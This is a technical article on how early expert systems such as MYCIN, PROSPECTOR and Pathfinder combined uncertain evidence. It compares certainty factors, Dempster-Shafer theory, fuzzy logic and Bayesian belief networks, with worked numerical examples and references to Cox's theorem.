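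The formula goes wrong here because it assumes that the findings are independent among cases where the conclusion is true. They cannot be, since they are independent in the whole population and both affect the probability of the conclusion. When the findings are certain, the error is small because the formula's answer and the correct answer are both close to 1.

The test was easier for PROSPECTOR than real use in two other ways. It used exact probabilities, which real experts do not supply, and it lacked the many layers of a real network, through which errors could grow or cancel. Yadrick and colleagues doubted that studying larger networks would yield general principles.

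### MYCIN's formulas and a reactor accident

Wise and Henrion tested MYCIN's formulas against the same kind of standard. They used the 1975 definition to convert CFs into probabilities, so their results depend on that definition as well as on the formulas. The errors would be different under Heckerman's likelihood-ratio interpretation.

Wise tried the minimum on two conditions that each had a prior of 0.5. In one version they were true together less often than if they had been independent, and in the other more often.

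| CFs of the two conditions | MYCIN's CF for "and" | Correct CF, rarely true together | Correct CF, often true together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 and −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| −0.8 and −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.99 | −0.89 |

The worst errors are in the last two rows. They would have done no harm in MYCIN, because the program discarded any rule whose premise had a CF of 0.2 or less. Where both conditions had support, the minimum was nearly right.

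Taking the minimum can still fail badly when the priors differ. Suppose a rule needs two independent conditions, one with a prior of 0.95 that nobody has asked about and another with a prior of 0.01 that the doctor has just confirmed. The probability that both are true has risen from about 0.01 to 0.95, but MYCIN takes the minimum of their certainty factors, 0 and 1, so it does not use the rule.

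To test a whole set of rules, Wise and Henrion borrowed one for diagnosing accidents in a nuclear reactor. It had nine rules, 18 propositions and four types of accident as conclusions. They added two rules, which gave a 1% chance of no accident and a 95% chance of exactly one. In each of four tests, they set the findings that pointed to one type of accident to 95% and all the other findings to 5%.

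In the test with printed figures, MYCIN's formulas were off by an average of 0.24 on the intermediate propositions, while a simplified probability method that assumed independence was off by 0.08. On a scale from 0 (no better than random guessing) to 1 (no error), MYCIN scored 0.09 and the simplified method 0.70. MYCIN did better on the four accident types, with a mean squared error of 0.04 against 0.12. The simplified method assigned a probability of 0.5 to any conclusion whose premise was false, which is probably why it did badly on the three accidents that had no evidence in their favour. Arbitrary assumptions can therefore also make a method that uses probabilities inaccurate.

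MYCIN's formulas overstated the strength of the evidence in the reactor data but had understated it for the simulated patients, so multiplying every CF by the same correction factor would not have fixed them. Wise and Henrion presented their four tests on one rule set as an illustration of their method, and the results give little indication of how often such errors occur in general.

### Experts who supply the numbers

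The simulations did not include the people who have to supply the numbers, and a formula that does worse in simulations might still do better in practice if experts find its numbers easier to give. Shimon Schocken of New York University tested this twice and got opposite results.

In the 1991 experiment, 12 doctoral students and three professors in a decision sciences department ranked ten invented job candidates by how likely each was to get tenure. Schocken then built a small rule base with each participant, linking facts on the résumé to research, teaching and service, and linking those three to academic success. He asked each participant for conditional probabilities in one session and certainty factors in another, two months apart. A full Bayesian method and a PROSPECTOR-style method used the probabilities, and MYCIN's formulas used the certainty factors. The pooled ranking of the three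 professors served as the correct answer.

The Bayesian method came closer to the professors' ranking than MYCIN's certainty factors did for 11 of the 15 participants. The probability of a result at least that lopsided by chance is 0.059. The PROSPECTOR-style method also did better than certainty factors (p = 0.017), and its rankings were very similar to the full Bayesian method's. Certainty factors were no better at reproducing a participant's own ranking, which counts against the idea that they suit the way people think. Schocken warned, though, that 15 participants might be too few to reveal such an advantage. The professors' ranking was an imperfect standard, because the three professors were also participants.

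Schocken and Wang (1992), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Empirical Validity*, ran a more controlled test with business students. Over six weeks the students studied invented companies that had repaid or defaulted on loans, and looked for patterns in whether each company was unionised, was private and sold to consumers. The researchers designed the data so that these three facts were conditionally independent and the data determined the correct ranking of the eight possible kinds of company. They dropped seven students who had learned nothing useful, which left 28.

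This time certainty factors did better than the PROSPECTOR-style method at matching both the correct ranking and the students' own rankings. The differences were modest, with significance levels of 0.05 and 0.1, and the two methods gave identical rankings for ten students. Certainty factors also ranked the companies better than the students did unaided.

Schocken and Wang's favoured explanation was that students had fewer chances to make errors with MYCIN's formula, because it needs one number for each finding and PROSPECTOR's needs two. They also wondered whether people find it easier to reason from evidence to conclusion, but students who had reasoned from conclusion to evidence during training did no better with the PROSPECTOR-style method.

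The design of the problem also removed the main ambiguity in certainty factors, which is whether they measure an update or a posterior. In 1991 Schocken asked how far a fact increased or decreased the participant's belief, which is an update. In 1992 the students said how strongly they believed that a company with a given feature would repay, which is a posterior. The researchers had made repayment and default about equally common. With a prior of 0.5, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio, so a program can use either answer in place of the other. If only 10% of the companies had repaid, a feature that raised belief in repayment to 0.5 would have been strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 9, but 0.5 would still have looked neutral on the students' scale.

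Both experiments measured only whether the methods put candidates or companies in the right order, not how far a user could trust a value such as 0.7 from the program.

### Pathfinder

Heckerman's comparison came closest to the missing test of MYCIN, because it kept one large medical knowledge base fixed and changed only the formulas. The system, Pathfinder, helped pathologists diagnose diseases from lymph node tissue. It covered 51 diseases and more than 130 features, most of them visible under a microscope. At first it used a formula that Heckerman's group had based on Shafer's theory of belief. The group then switched it to Bayes' theorem without telling the expert pathologist, who ran several cases and exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

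The formal experiment compared three methods:

- *Simple Bayes* is the idiot-Bayes model, applied after Heckerman's group had merged features that were obviously related, such as the size and the distribution of dead tissue.
- *Odds-likelihood* multiplies the odds of each disease separately by likelihood ratios, as PROSPECTOR did and as van Melle's formula does under Heckerman's translation. The resulting probabilities did not add up to 1, so Heckerman rescaled them.
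- *Naive Dempster–Shafer* was the group's original formula. It takes the posterior probability of a disease given each feature alone and combines these with 1 − (1 − X)(1 − Y), which is MYCIN's function for supporting evidence.

All three methods used the same probabilities from the same expert. He had found it much harder to judge likelihood ratios than to say how often a feature occurs with a disease, so the program calculated the ratios from his other answers.

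The third method treats posteriors as if they were updates, the mistake that MYCIN's interviews had encouraged. Suppose three diseases have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a pathologist reports ten features that are equally common in all three. These features carry no information, so the probabilities should stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The formula instead gives 0.999, 0.97 and 0.89, which become 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31 after rescaling, so the difference between the diseases nearly disappears.

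Heckerman judged the methods against the expert's own probabilities for each case, given first unaided and then after he had seen the three methods' results. The expert also rated the results directly. A second measure took account of the harm of a wrong diagnosis. A patient whose viral infection is mistaken for cat-scratch disease takes unnecessary antibiotics for a few weeks, but one whose Hodgkin's disease is mistaken for a viral infection misses a treatment with a 90% chance of a cure, and by the time the disease is obvious the chance has fallen below 20%.

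Simple Bayes did best in the Pathfinder experiment. In *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, a later account of the project, Heckerman (2019) describes the losing methods as the certainty factor model and the Dempster–Shafer theory. That description is a little unfair to MYCIN, because Pathfinder did not use MYCIN's rules. The test also covered only one field and one expert, and Heckerman warned against applying the result to others. But the experiment did refute a claim he had heard at three successive workshops on uncertainty in AI, that the choice of method makes no real difference in large practical systems.

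### When the errors were harmless

MYCIN's task was unusually tolerant of errors in ranking. If its formulas put two organisms in the wrong order, with CFs of 0.8 and 0.75, both would usually stay on the list and the patient would get drugs for both. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges that if MYCIN had had to name a single best diagnosis, there would have been reason to doubt that the organism with the highest CF was correct. Pathfinder's task was less tolerant, because a pathologist has to decide between Hodgkin's disease and a viral infection, and no treatment covers both.

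MYCIN also seldom had to combine much evidence, whereas in Pathfinder many features bore on each disease, so the formulas mattered far more there.

Wrong probabilities can still rank options correctly if the errors are similar for every option, but PROSPECTOR's errors depended on how sure the geologist was. In the earlier network with two findings and a prior of 0.05, a geologist might put both findings at 0.5 at one site, and at another be certain that the first finding is absent and the second present. PROSPECTOR gives the first site 0.84 and the second 0.67. The correct probabilities are 0.57 and 0.70, so a company that could afford to drill only one site would choose the wrong one.

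## Must a calculus of uncertainty obey the laws of probability?

Many of these tests counted any departure from probability theory as an error, a standard that much of the AI community did not accept in the 1980s. Defenders of probability had a strong argument that anyone who wants a single number for each proposition, and accepts a few conditions on how the numbers fit together, ends up with probabilities, though perhaps on a different scale. Most rival methods drop one of these conditions, often because their numbers measure something else. But none of them lets a program draw strong conclusions from several pieces of evidence without knowing how the pieces are related.

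### Probability as belief

In *In Defense of Probability* (1985), Peter Cheeseman, a researcher at SRI International, blamed most of the hostility to probability on the idea that it must be a frequency. If the probability of an infection is the fraction of past patients with the same findings who had it, and there was only one such patient, who was infected, then the probability is 1. Cheeseman instead defined probability as a measure of a person's belief in a proposition, given particular evidence. Under this definition, two doctors with different evidence can hold different probabilities without contradicting each other.

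Critics complained that a single probability cannot distinguish knowledge from ignorance. Cheeseman answered with an example about dice. Someone who knows that a die is fair gives a six a probability of 1/6, and so does someone who knows that a die is loaded but not which face it favours. Only the second person expects to change that probability after watching more throws. Similarly, if a black box prints decimal digits, the probability that the next digit is 7 is 0.1 before anyone has seen any output. It is still 0.1 after 10,000 digits in which every digit was equally common, but the standard deviation of the estimate has shrunk to about 0.003. Cheeseman concluded that one number is enough for a decision that must be made immediately, and that a second is useful only if the decision-maker could gather more evidence first.

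### Cox's theorem

Cheeseman's claim that AI needed nothing besides probability relied on a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. Cox asked what properties any reasonable measure of belief must have, without mentioning frequencies. Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz (1986), in *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning*, restated his premises as seven properties and used them to find where each rival method departs from probability.

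| Property | What it requires | Who drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Each proposition is precise enough for an all-knowing observer to call it true or false | Fuzzy logic, for vague statements |
| Scalar continuity | A single real number expresses a degree of belief | Dempster–Shafer theory, as a side effect |
| Completeness | Every well-defined proposition can have a degree of belief | Dempster–Shafer theory |
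| Context dependency | Belief in one proposition can depend on belief in others | None of these |
| Hypothetical conditioning | Belief in "A and B" follows from belief in A and belief in B supposing that A is true | Fuzzy logic, when its numbers stand for belief |
| Complementarity | Belief in "not A" follows from belief in A, and falls as it rises | Dempster–Shafer theory, as a side effect |
| Consistency | Logically equivalent propositions get equal belief | None of these |

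The proof calculates one belief in two ways. Let F be the function that hypothetical conditioning calls for. Let x be the belief in A, y the belief in B supposing A, and z the belief in C supposing both. To get the belief in all three, a program can combine A with B and then add C, or combine B with C and then add A. The answers must agree, so

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

Multiplication has this property. Cox showed that any sufficiently smooth F that has it for all values becomes multiplication when the numbers are suitably rescaled. A similar argument about "not" shows that, on a suitable scale, the beliefs in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. Bayes' theorem follows. The rescaling doesn't matter, since PROSPECTOR's odds, for instance, are probabilities on another scale.

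The table omits certainty factors because their 1975 definition and their combining function contradict each other on whether the order of the findings matters. Horvitz and colleagues classed Heckerman's repaired version as probability theory with extra independence assumptions.

The theorem does not support everything Cheeseman wanted it to. It constrains how beliefs relate to one another, but it does not determine which propositions a model should include or where its initial numbers come from. Horvitz and colleagues explicitly set those two tasks aside. PROSPECTOR's experts supplied probabilities and likelihood ratios, but these were inconsistent with each other.

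### Halpern's counterexample

Cox's proof needs the equation for F to hold for all values of x, y and z. Halpern showed in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (2011; conference version 1996) that the premises do not guarantee this when a model has only finitely many states.

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, constructed a model with 12 states. Its beliefs lie between 0 and 1, the belief in "not A" is always 1 minus the belief in A, and a smooth function F gives the belief in every "A and B". But no rescaling turns these beliefs into probabilities. The values 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 all occur in the model, and so does each neighbouring pair. In probability theory their product is 3/19, whichever pair is multiplied first. Halpern's F gives 3/19 if the first pair is combined first and slightly less if the second is. This causes no contradiction in the model because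 no chain of propositions uses all three values.

Paul Snow replied that Cox had seen the gap and had assumed outright that the equation held for all values. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, accepted the correction but thought it left the theorem no more convincing, because the assumption is a strong one. Jeff Paris had published a rigorous proof in 1994, but it requires degrees of belief to be dense between 0 and 1, so the model must be infinite. Halpern described two ways to include finite models. One is to imagine adding irrelevant propositions, such as coin tosses, to the model, and the other is to require the same F to work for a large family of models.

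The second of these suits expert systems well. EMYCIN's users applied one set of combining functions to blood clotting, lung tests and structural engineering, and anyone who wants to reuse functions this way has nearly accepted the premise. The counterexample also does little to support the rival methods, because its beliefs differ from probabilities by a tiny amount and are very unlike the ones those methods produce. Still, every version of the theorem that Halpern knew of rules out scales with finitely many grades of belief, the kind most doctors probably use. According to *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015), no single proof then covered both a pair of dice and the infinite spaces that some modern statistical methods need.

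### The betting argument

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed another argument for probability in the 1920s and 1930s, and it works as well with two propositions as with infinitely many. They treated a degree of belief as the price at which a person would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true. Suppose a doctor believes "streptococcus" to degree 0.7 and "not streptococcus" to degree 0.1. An opponent buys both tickets from him for 80 cents and collects $1 whatever the laboratory finds. If the two prices add to more than $1, the opponent sells him both tickets instead. Only prices that obey the laws of probability protect the doctor from a set of bets that is certain to lose him money, which philosophers call a Dutch book.

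The argument assumes that the doctor names a single price at which he will both buy and sell a ticket. A doctor who will pay up to 70 cents for the streptococcus ticket but will not sell one for less than 90 cannot lose money in this way. This assumption is much like Cox's requirement of a single number, so someone who rejects one will probably reject the other.

### Dempster–Shafer theory

Dempster–Shafer theory allows a program to leave some belief uncommitted, as the expert who refused the 0.3 may have done. A rule that supports streptococcus with 0.7 assigns nothing to "not streptococcus" and the remaining 0.3 to the whole list of possible organisms. In *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, a chapter of the 1984 book on MYCIN, Gordon and Shortliffe proposed reading MYCIN's certainty factors this way, but had not yet tried it in the program.

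Suppose one rule supports *Pseudomonas* with 0.4 and another counts against it with 0.8. Dempster's rule of combination multiplies every portion of belief from the first rule by every portion from the second:

| | 0.8 on "not *Pseudomonas*" | 0.2 uncommitted |
|---|---|---|
| **0.4 on *Pseudomonas*** | 0.32, contradiction | 0.08 on *Pseudomonas* |
| **0.6 uncommitted** | 0.48 on "not *Pseudomonas*" | 0.12 uncommitted |

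The program discards the contradictory 0.32 and divides the other values by their sum, 0.68. That leaves a belief of 0.118 in *Pseudomonas*, 0.706 in "not *Pseudomonas*" and 0.176 uncommitted. The plausibility of *Pseudomonas* is 1 − 0.706, or 0.294, so its belief interval runs from 0.118 to 0.294.

MYCIN's way of combining certainty factors is closely related to Dempster's rule. When two rules support *Pseudomonas* with 0.4 and 0.7, both methods give 0.82. When the rules disagree, as in the table, van Melle's formula gives −0.667. Dempster's rule gives a plausibility of 0.294 for *Pseudomonas* and 0.882 for its negation, a ratio of 1/3. Read as a likelihood ratio, this is a certainty factor of −0.667 in Heckerman's translation. The certainty factor therefore keeps the balance between the two sides but loses the amount of evidence on each. Rules of 0.8 and −0.8 give a certainty factor of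 0, as if there were no evidence, whereas Dempster's rule leaves a belief of 0.44 on each side.

The methods differ more when hypotheses compete. If one rule supports *Pseudomonas* with 0.4 and another supports streptococcus with 0.7, MYCIN keeps both numbers, although they add up to more than 1. Dempster's rule lowers them to 0.17 and 0.58. Dempster's method also lets a program assign belief to a group, such as the Enterobacteriaceae, without choosing one of its members. MYCIN's rules had to spread such evidence over a list of organisms, using certainty factors that Gordon and Shortliffe admitted were "based more on guesswork than on solid data".

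Dempster-Shafer theory can require a lot of computation because it assigns belief to groups of hypotheses as well as to single ones. Ten hypotheses form 1,024 subsets, and any of them except the empty set may hold belief. Gordon and Shortliffe could keep the arithmetic fast only when each rule concerned a single organism.

Shafer (2013), in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the mid-1980s, explained what these numbers mean with an acquaintance called Fred. Fred reports truthfully 80% of the time and otherwise says whatever comes into his head. He announces that the streets are slippery. That gives Shafer a belief of 0.8 that they are slippery and 0 that they are not. The 0.8 is the probability that Fred's remark is good evidence, not the probability of slippery streets. To get that, a Bayesian needs a prior, p, and the chance, q, that a careless remark happens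 to be right:

P(slippery | remark) = (0.8p + 0.2pq) / [0.8p + 0.2pq + 0.2(1 − p)(1 − q)]

With q at 0.5, the Bayesian probability is 0.90 for a prior p of 0.5, 0.50 for a prior of 0.1, and 0.08 for a prior of 0.01. Shafer's belief is 0.8 in all three cases. He agreed that the Bayesian answer is better when there is good evidence for p and q, but found it less convincing when they are guesses. He thought q was the weaker of the two because he had no idea how often Fred's careless remarks came true. But on a dry day in July, a program that reported only 0.8 would badly mislead its user unless somebody added the weather as separate evidence. Laskey (2013), in *Belief in Belief Functions*, another paper from the 1980s, showed that two situations can produce the same belief numbers even though their Bayesian probabilities differ.

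The advantage of Dempster-Shafer theory is clearest when there is no evidence. Gordon and Shortliffe imagined a physician who knows only that a patient's jaundice comes from hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones or pancreatic cancer. Cheeseman's policy of spreading probability evenly gives each cause 0.25. If the physician lists two types of hepatitis separately, the probability of hepatitis rises to 0.4 without any new evidence. In Dempster-Shafer theory, the belief stays uncommitted however the list is divided. Cheeseman answered that real problems come with background knowledge, which should settle how to count the possibilities and usually makes the priors unequal.

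A doctor who should treat *Pseudomonas* whenever its probability exceeds 0.2 cannot decide from an interval of 0.118 to 0.294. Philippe Smets, a contributor to Clark, Baldwin and colleagues' *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"* (late 1980s), accepted that bets must follow the laws of probability. He proposed converting beliefs into probabilities only when a decision is due, by sharing each portion of belief equally among the hypotheses it covers. The resulting probabilities again depend on how somebody has divided the list of hypotheses.

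The conversion can also give inconsistent betting probabilities when new evidence arrives. In Smets's example, a witness says that a murderer was male, and the suspects are Robert, John and Mary. If the testimony is given a belief of 0.8, the betting probabilities are 0.467 for Robert, 0.467 for John and 0.067 for Mary. If the police then clear John, Smets's method raises Robert to 0.90, but conditioning the original probabilities gives 0.875. An opponent could buy a ticket that pays $1 if Robert is guilty for 87.5 cents, refundable if John is guilty, and sell it back for 90 cents after the police cleared John.

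### Fuzzy logic

Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy logic measures how well a vague description fits, rather than how likely a statement is to be true. Everybody may know that a man is 1.75 metres tall and still disagree about whether he is "tall", so a fuzzy logician might call him tall to degree 0.6. In the commentaries that Clark and colleagues collected, Jim Baldwin suggested reading this kind of number as the share of people who would accept the word.

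Fuzzy logic uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", as MYCIN and PROSPECTOR did. These functions are defensible for vague words, since a man of borderline height might reasonably count as "tall and not tall" to degree 0.5. But with probabilities they can give an impossible combination an even chance, such as the rock body being both Devonian and Carboniferous when it had to be one or the other. The minimum does not depend on how one fact bears on another, which is why Horvitz and colleagues found that fuzzy logic violates hypothetical conditioning when its numbers stand for belief.

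Fuzzy logic loses precision about what the number refers to. Horvitz and colleagues imagined a physician who tells his patient that cancer is "somewhat likely" and that patients "usually" survive the operation. A patient deciding whether to have surgery needs more precise information than that. Zadeh thought it was a mistake to compare the methods on one scale, because each suits a different kind of uncertainty. He gave the example of a forecast that the price of oil "is not likely to increase substantially in the near future", in which nearly every term is vague. Most of MYCIN's conclusions, such as that an organism is a streptococcus, were not vague in this way, though whether an organism is "significant" may be partly a matter of words.

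### INFERNO's bounds

Quinlan kept probability but would not assume independence unless the user asserted it. His program INFERNO stores two numbers for every proposition, the lowest probability that it is true and the lowest probability that it is false. Values of 0.55 and 0.35 mean that the proposition's probability lies between 0.55 and 0.65, the range compatible with everything the user has stated. INFERNO also passes information in both directions along a rule. If "A and B" has a probability of at least 0.55, then A and B must each have a probability of at least 0.55. An engineer can therefore assume a fault and ask what else to expect, which AL/X did not allow.

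This caution makes INFERNO's conclusions weak. If two rules of 0.7 support the same hypothesis and the evidence for both is certain, the lower bound stays at 0.7, while MYCIN reaches 0.91. A program that doesn't know how the findings are related has no grounds for going higher. Quinlan tried INFERNO on several problems and found it relatively weak at only one, judging an opponent's poker hand, where a player can calculate some of the prior probabilities.

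INFERNO could detect conflicting answers, which AL/X and PROSPECTOR could not do. In one oil-rig case, the user was certain that a separator had shut down because of high pressure, and nearly certain that a test of the pressure controller had found no problem. INFERNO flagged these answers as incompatible with the rules and listed possible repairs, starting with the one that changed the numbers least. That first repair raised the probability of a bad test result from almost 0 to 0.204. After the change, INFERNO put the probability that a closed inlet valve had caused the high pressure between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.91 from AL/X.

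Quinlan guaranteed that INFERNO's bounds follow from the user's inputs. The guarantee is limited because INFERNO treats the strength of a rule as a constraint that no further evidence can weaken. If a stain supports streptococcus with strength 0.7 and a later culture rules out streptococcus, a Bayesian program lowers the probability to 0, while INFERNO reports a contradiction. Quinlan had removed the assumption that findings are independent, but each rule still needed a strength that held whatever else was true, and Clancey's umbrella rules had shown how hard such numbers are to find.

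### Reasons in place of numbers

Other researchers wanted programs to record the reasons for believing a conclusion. Paul Cohen of the University of Massachusetts called these records endorsements. The listener in Henrion's Chernobyl example needs such a record, because he can withdraw a belief based on the reports only if he remembers that it came from them. A program can use endorsements to identify what kind of uncertainty it faces and so what to do next, such as look for another source. But Cohen conceded in his reply to Clark and colleagues that he had had little success in combining them. Cheeseman regarded endorsements as ordinary bookkeeping about the evidence behind a conditional probability. He added that a method without numbers can pick out the most probable explanation, but cannot show that even this one is unlikely.

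Cohen thought the debate had concentrated too much on degrees of belief. In his view, the best AI programs dealt with uncertainty by choosing carefully what to do and in what order. His example was Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program that used the redundancy in speech to decide which inferences to try first.

In *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction*, Jon Doyle (1983) observed that experts state rules readily but hesitate over the numbers. He suspected that a number often concealed exceptions which the expert could name if pressed. His rules have the form "A without B gives C": the program concludes C if it has concluded A and has not concluded B. The rule that a petechial rash suggests *Neisseria* unless the patient has leukaemia fits this form. When the program gets a case wrong, the rule's author adds an exception instead of lowering a number from 0.7 to 0.6,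 and the program can explain its conclusion by listing its assumptions. Doyle expected this to take no more work overall, since anyone improving a numerical system has to analyse the same cases.

This method does not record how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. If 6% of patients with certain findings have a dangerous infection, the natural default is "no infection", although a doctor who treats any risk above 5% should prescribe a drug. Doyle suggested recovering degrees of belief by collecting every set of conclusions that the rules allow and halving a set's weight for each extra statement it contains. In his example, a proposition and its negation each get 1/2, and two rival answers to a question that arises only if the proposition is true each get 1/4. These numbers depend on how many statements the rule writer included. Doyle admitted that he had no complete way of combining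 his rules with measured frequencies.

### Shafer on the need for a design

Shafer (1987), in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, argued that even belief functions need more structure than if-then rules alone provide. He did not think that replacing Bayes' theorem with belief functions would justify having a program combine rules one at a time.

His earlier paper shows why with an example about Fred and a thermometer. Fred, who is truthful 80% of the time, says that the streets are slippery. The thermometer, which works 99% of the time, reads 31 degrees Fahrenheit, and Shafer knows that traffic keeps ice from forming at that temperature. If Fred's carelessness has nothing to do with the thermometer, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.04 that the streets are slippery and 0.95 that they are not. Suppose instead that Fred regularly sees the thermometer and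 has a 90% chance of talking carelessly if it is broken, while the overall rates remain 80% and 99%. Each source on its own gives the same belief as before, but together they give a belief of only 0.005 that the streets are slippery. A program that has only two rules with the numbers 0.8 and 0.99 cannot determine which answer to give, because the answer depends on how Fred and the thermometer are related.

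A Bayesian has to make such choices too, and Shafer thought the most important was which facts to treat as new evidence and which to use in setting the prior. For each fact treated as new evidence, the Bayesian must judge how probable it would have been under each hypothesis, and there may be nothing left to base that judgment on. In Shafer's account, MYCIN and PROSPECTOR compromised between this kind of design and the freedom to add and remove rules. Dempster's rule restores some of that freedom, but only for independent evidence.

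Shafer expected Bayesian designs to suit systems that repeatedly face the same conditions, and belief functions to suit cases with unusual combinations of evidence. He expected neither to match human judgment, which he thought was flexible because people can design a new argument for each problem as well as carry one out.

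## How did belief networks replace uncertain rules?

A belief network records which facts bear directly on which others, the kind of design that Shafer thought if-then rules lacked. The builder draws a node for each uncertain variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, usually from cause to effect. The arrows must never lead back to where they started. Each variable also gets a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of one entry from each table:

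P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × P(x₂ | parents of x₂) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Any joint probability distribution can be written as a product of conditional probabilities, one for each variable given all the variables listed before it. For each variable, a belief network leaves out the earlier variables that make no difference once its parents are known, so every missing arrow is a claim of conditional independence.

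The geneticist Sewall Wright used graphs of this kind in 1921, but the AI version was influenced by PROSPECTOR. According to *Heckerthoughts* (Heckerman, 2023), PROSPECTOR's inference network inspired the decision analysts Ron Howard and Jim Matheson to create influence diagrams, which add decisions and preferences to the graph. Judea Pearl heard Howard talk about these and began his own work on networks. *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (Pearl, 1986) reversed the direction of the rules. MYCIN's rules ran from symptom to disease, while Pearl's tables contain statements such as "if the fingerprint is this suspect's, expect this laboratory reading".

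### Burglary, earthquake and alarm

Heckerman drew a network for Mr Holmes, whose burglar alarm can also respond to an earthquake. Arrows run from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, from the alarm to two phone calls, one from Dr Watson (the joker) and one from Mrs Gibbons (the reliable neighbour), and from the earthquake to a newscast. A burglary has a probability of 0.0001 and an earthquake 0.0003. The alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if there is only a burglary, 0.2 if there is only an earthquake, 0.96 if there are both and 0.01 if there is neither.

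Suppose Holmes knows that the alarm is sounding. The table applies these numbers to 100 million nights.

| What happened | Nights | Nights when the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99,960,003 | 999,600 |
| Burglary only | 9,997 | 9,497 |
| Earthquake only | 29,997 | 5,999 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

The alarm sounds on about 1,015,000 nights, and 9,500 of them include a burglary, so the probability of a burglary when the alarm sounds is about 1 in 107. If Holmes then learns for certain that there was an earthquake, only the last two rows remain possible. They contain 6,002 alarms and 3 burglaries, so the earthquake explains away most of the evidence for a burglary and lowers its probability to roughly 1 in 2,000.

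The alarm multiplies the odds of a burglary by 94 when Holmes doesn't know whether there was an earthquake, but by only 4.8 when he knows there was one. Heckerman's formula converts these multipliers to certainty factors (CFs) of 0.99 and 0.79. A rule from "alarm" to "burglary" can store only one of these CFs, whereas the network stores neither and calculates whichever one applies.

All five CFs in Heckerman's rules are correct translations of the network's probabilities. Watson is twice as likely to phone if the alarm is sounding (0.8 against 0.4), which gives a CF of 0.5, and Mrs Gibbons is ten times as likely (0.4 against 0.04), which gives 0.9. The newscast has a probability of 0.9 after an earthquake and 0.0002 otherwise, which gives 0.9998. The rules still give wrong answers when a program chains them together, as they did on this story earlier. The next table shows the probability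 of a burglary in chances out of 10,000. The figures for the rules come from converting the final CF back to a likelihood ratio and applying that to the prior.

| What Holmes has heard | Network | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Both phone calls | 16 | 17 |
| Both phone calls and the newscast | 6 | 79 |
| The newscast only | 1 | 17 |

The rules work well while every inference runs from effect to cause, but their answer is wrong by a factor of 13 once the newscast introduces a second cause.

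### The builders' complaints

MYCIN's builders had rejected a full probability model because it needed too many numbers. The six variables in Holmes's story have 64 possible states, so a full table needs 63 numbers, but the network needs only 12. The difference grows with the number of variables, as it would if Holmes also considered the date (his neighbour may be playing an April Fool's trick), whether Mrs Gibbons has been drinking, whether a door was forced and whether books have fallen.

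| Variable | Parents | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | none | 1 |
| Earthquake | none | 1 |
| First of April | none | 1 |
| Mrs Gibbons has been drinking | none | 1 |
| Alarm | burglary, earthquake | 4 |
| Newscast | earthquake | 2 |
| Fallen books | earthquake | 2 |
| Forced door | burglary | 2 |
| Watson's call | alarm, first of April | 4 |
| Mrs Gibbons's call | alarm, drinking | 4 |

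The ten variables need 22 numbers instead of 1,023. One hypothesis with nine conditionally independent findings would need 19, so Holmes's more realistic structure needs only three more. The reduction depends on the graph being sparse. If an arrow joined every pair of variables, the tables would again contain 1,023 numbers.

Another complaint was that an expert who added a rule would have to relate it to all the others. In a belief network, the expert only has to name the new variable's parents and fill in its probability table. Pearl pointed out that these separate judgments are guaranteed to be consistent. This rules out the contradictions in PROSPECTOR's numbers. A finding that bears on two hypotheses has one table, with a row for each combination of the two, and the program calculates how common the finding is. In *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, Henrion, Breese and Horvitz called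 this a simple solution to a problem PROSPECTOR had left unsolved.

Belief networks still lose some of the convenience of rules. If Holmes discovers that his cat can set off the alarm, he has to expand the alarm's table from four numbers to eight. He also has to supply priors, which MYCIN did not require. Henrion and colleagues thought rough priors were well worth having. Mononucleosis is fairly common and Hodgkin's disease is rare, but they can look alike in a lymph node biopsy, so a doctor who ignores how common they are may choose the wrong treatment.

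Independence is also easier to inspect. Clancey and Yu had disagreed about whether the findings in the meningitis rules were independent, and nothing in the rules recorded either man's opinion. In a network, anyone can see the claim in the graph and dispute it. Pearl gave a test for finding all the consequences of such claims without using any numbers. Take a path that runs through a middle variable:

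- If the middle variable is a link in a chain, or a common cause of its two neighbours, observing it blocks the path.
- If the middle variable is a common effect of its two neighbours, the path is blocked until somebody observes that effect or something further down that results from it.

Two variables are independent, given what has been observed, if every path between them is blocked. The path from the newscast to the burglary is blocked at the alarm, a common effect, so the newscast is irrelevant to burglary until a neighbour phones. Pearl thought people judged dependence much more easily than they estimated probabilities, and he noted that the independences in the graph hold even if the expert is careless with the numbers.

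### Noisy-or

A variable with many parents still needs a large table. A fever with ten possible causes has 1,024 combinations of causes, and no doctor could give a probability for each. Network builders often fill in such a table with a formula called the noisy-or. Each cause i has a probability pᵢ of producing the effect by itself, and

P(effect | the causes present) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

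For two causes this is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, the same formula that MYCIN used to accumulate supporting evidence. Builders usually add a "leak", the probability that the effect occurs when none of the listed causes is present, so the fever needs 11 numbers. In the example of Holmes's alarm, the leak is 0.01 and the two causes give 0.95 and 0.2 when each occurs alone. The formula then gives 0.96 when both occur, matching Heckerman's table.

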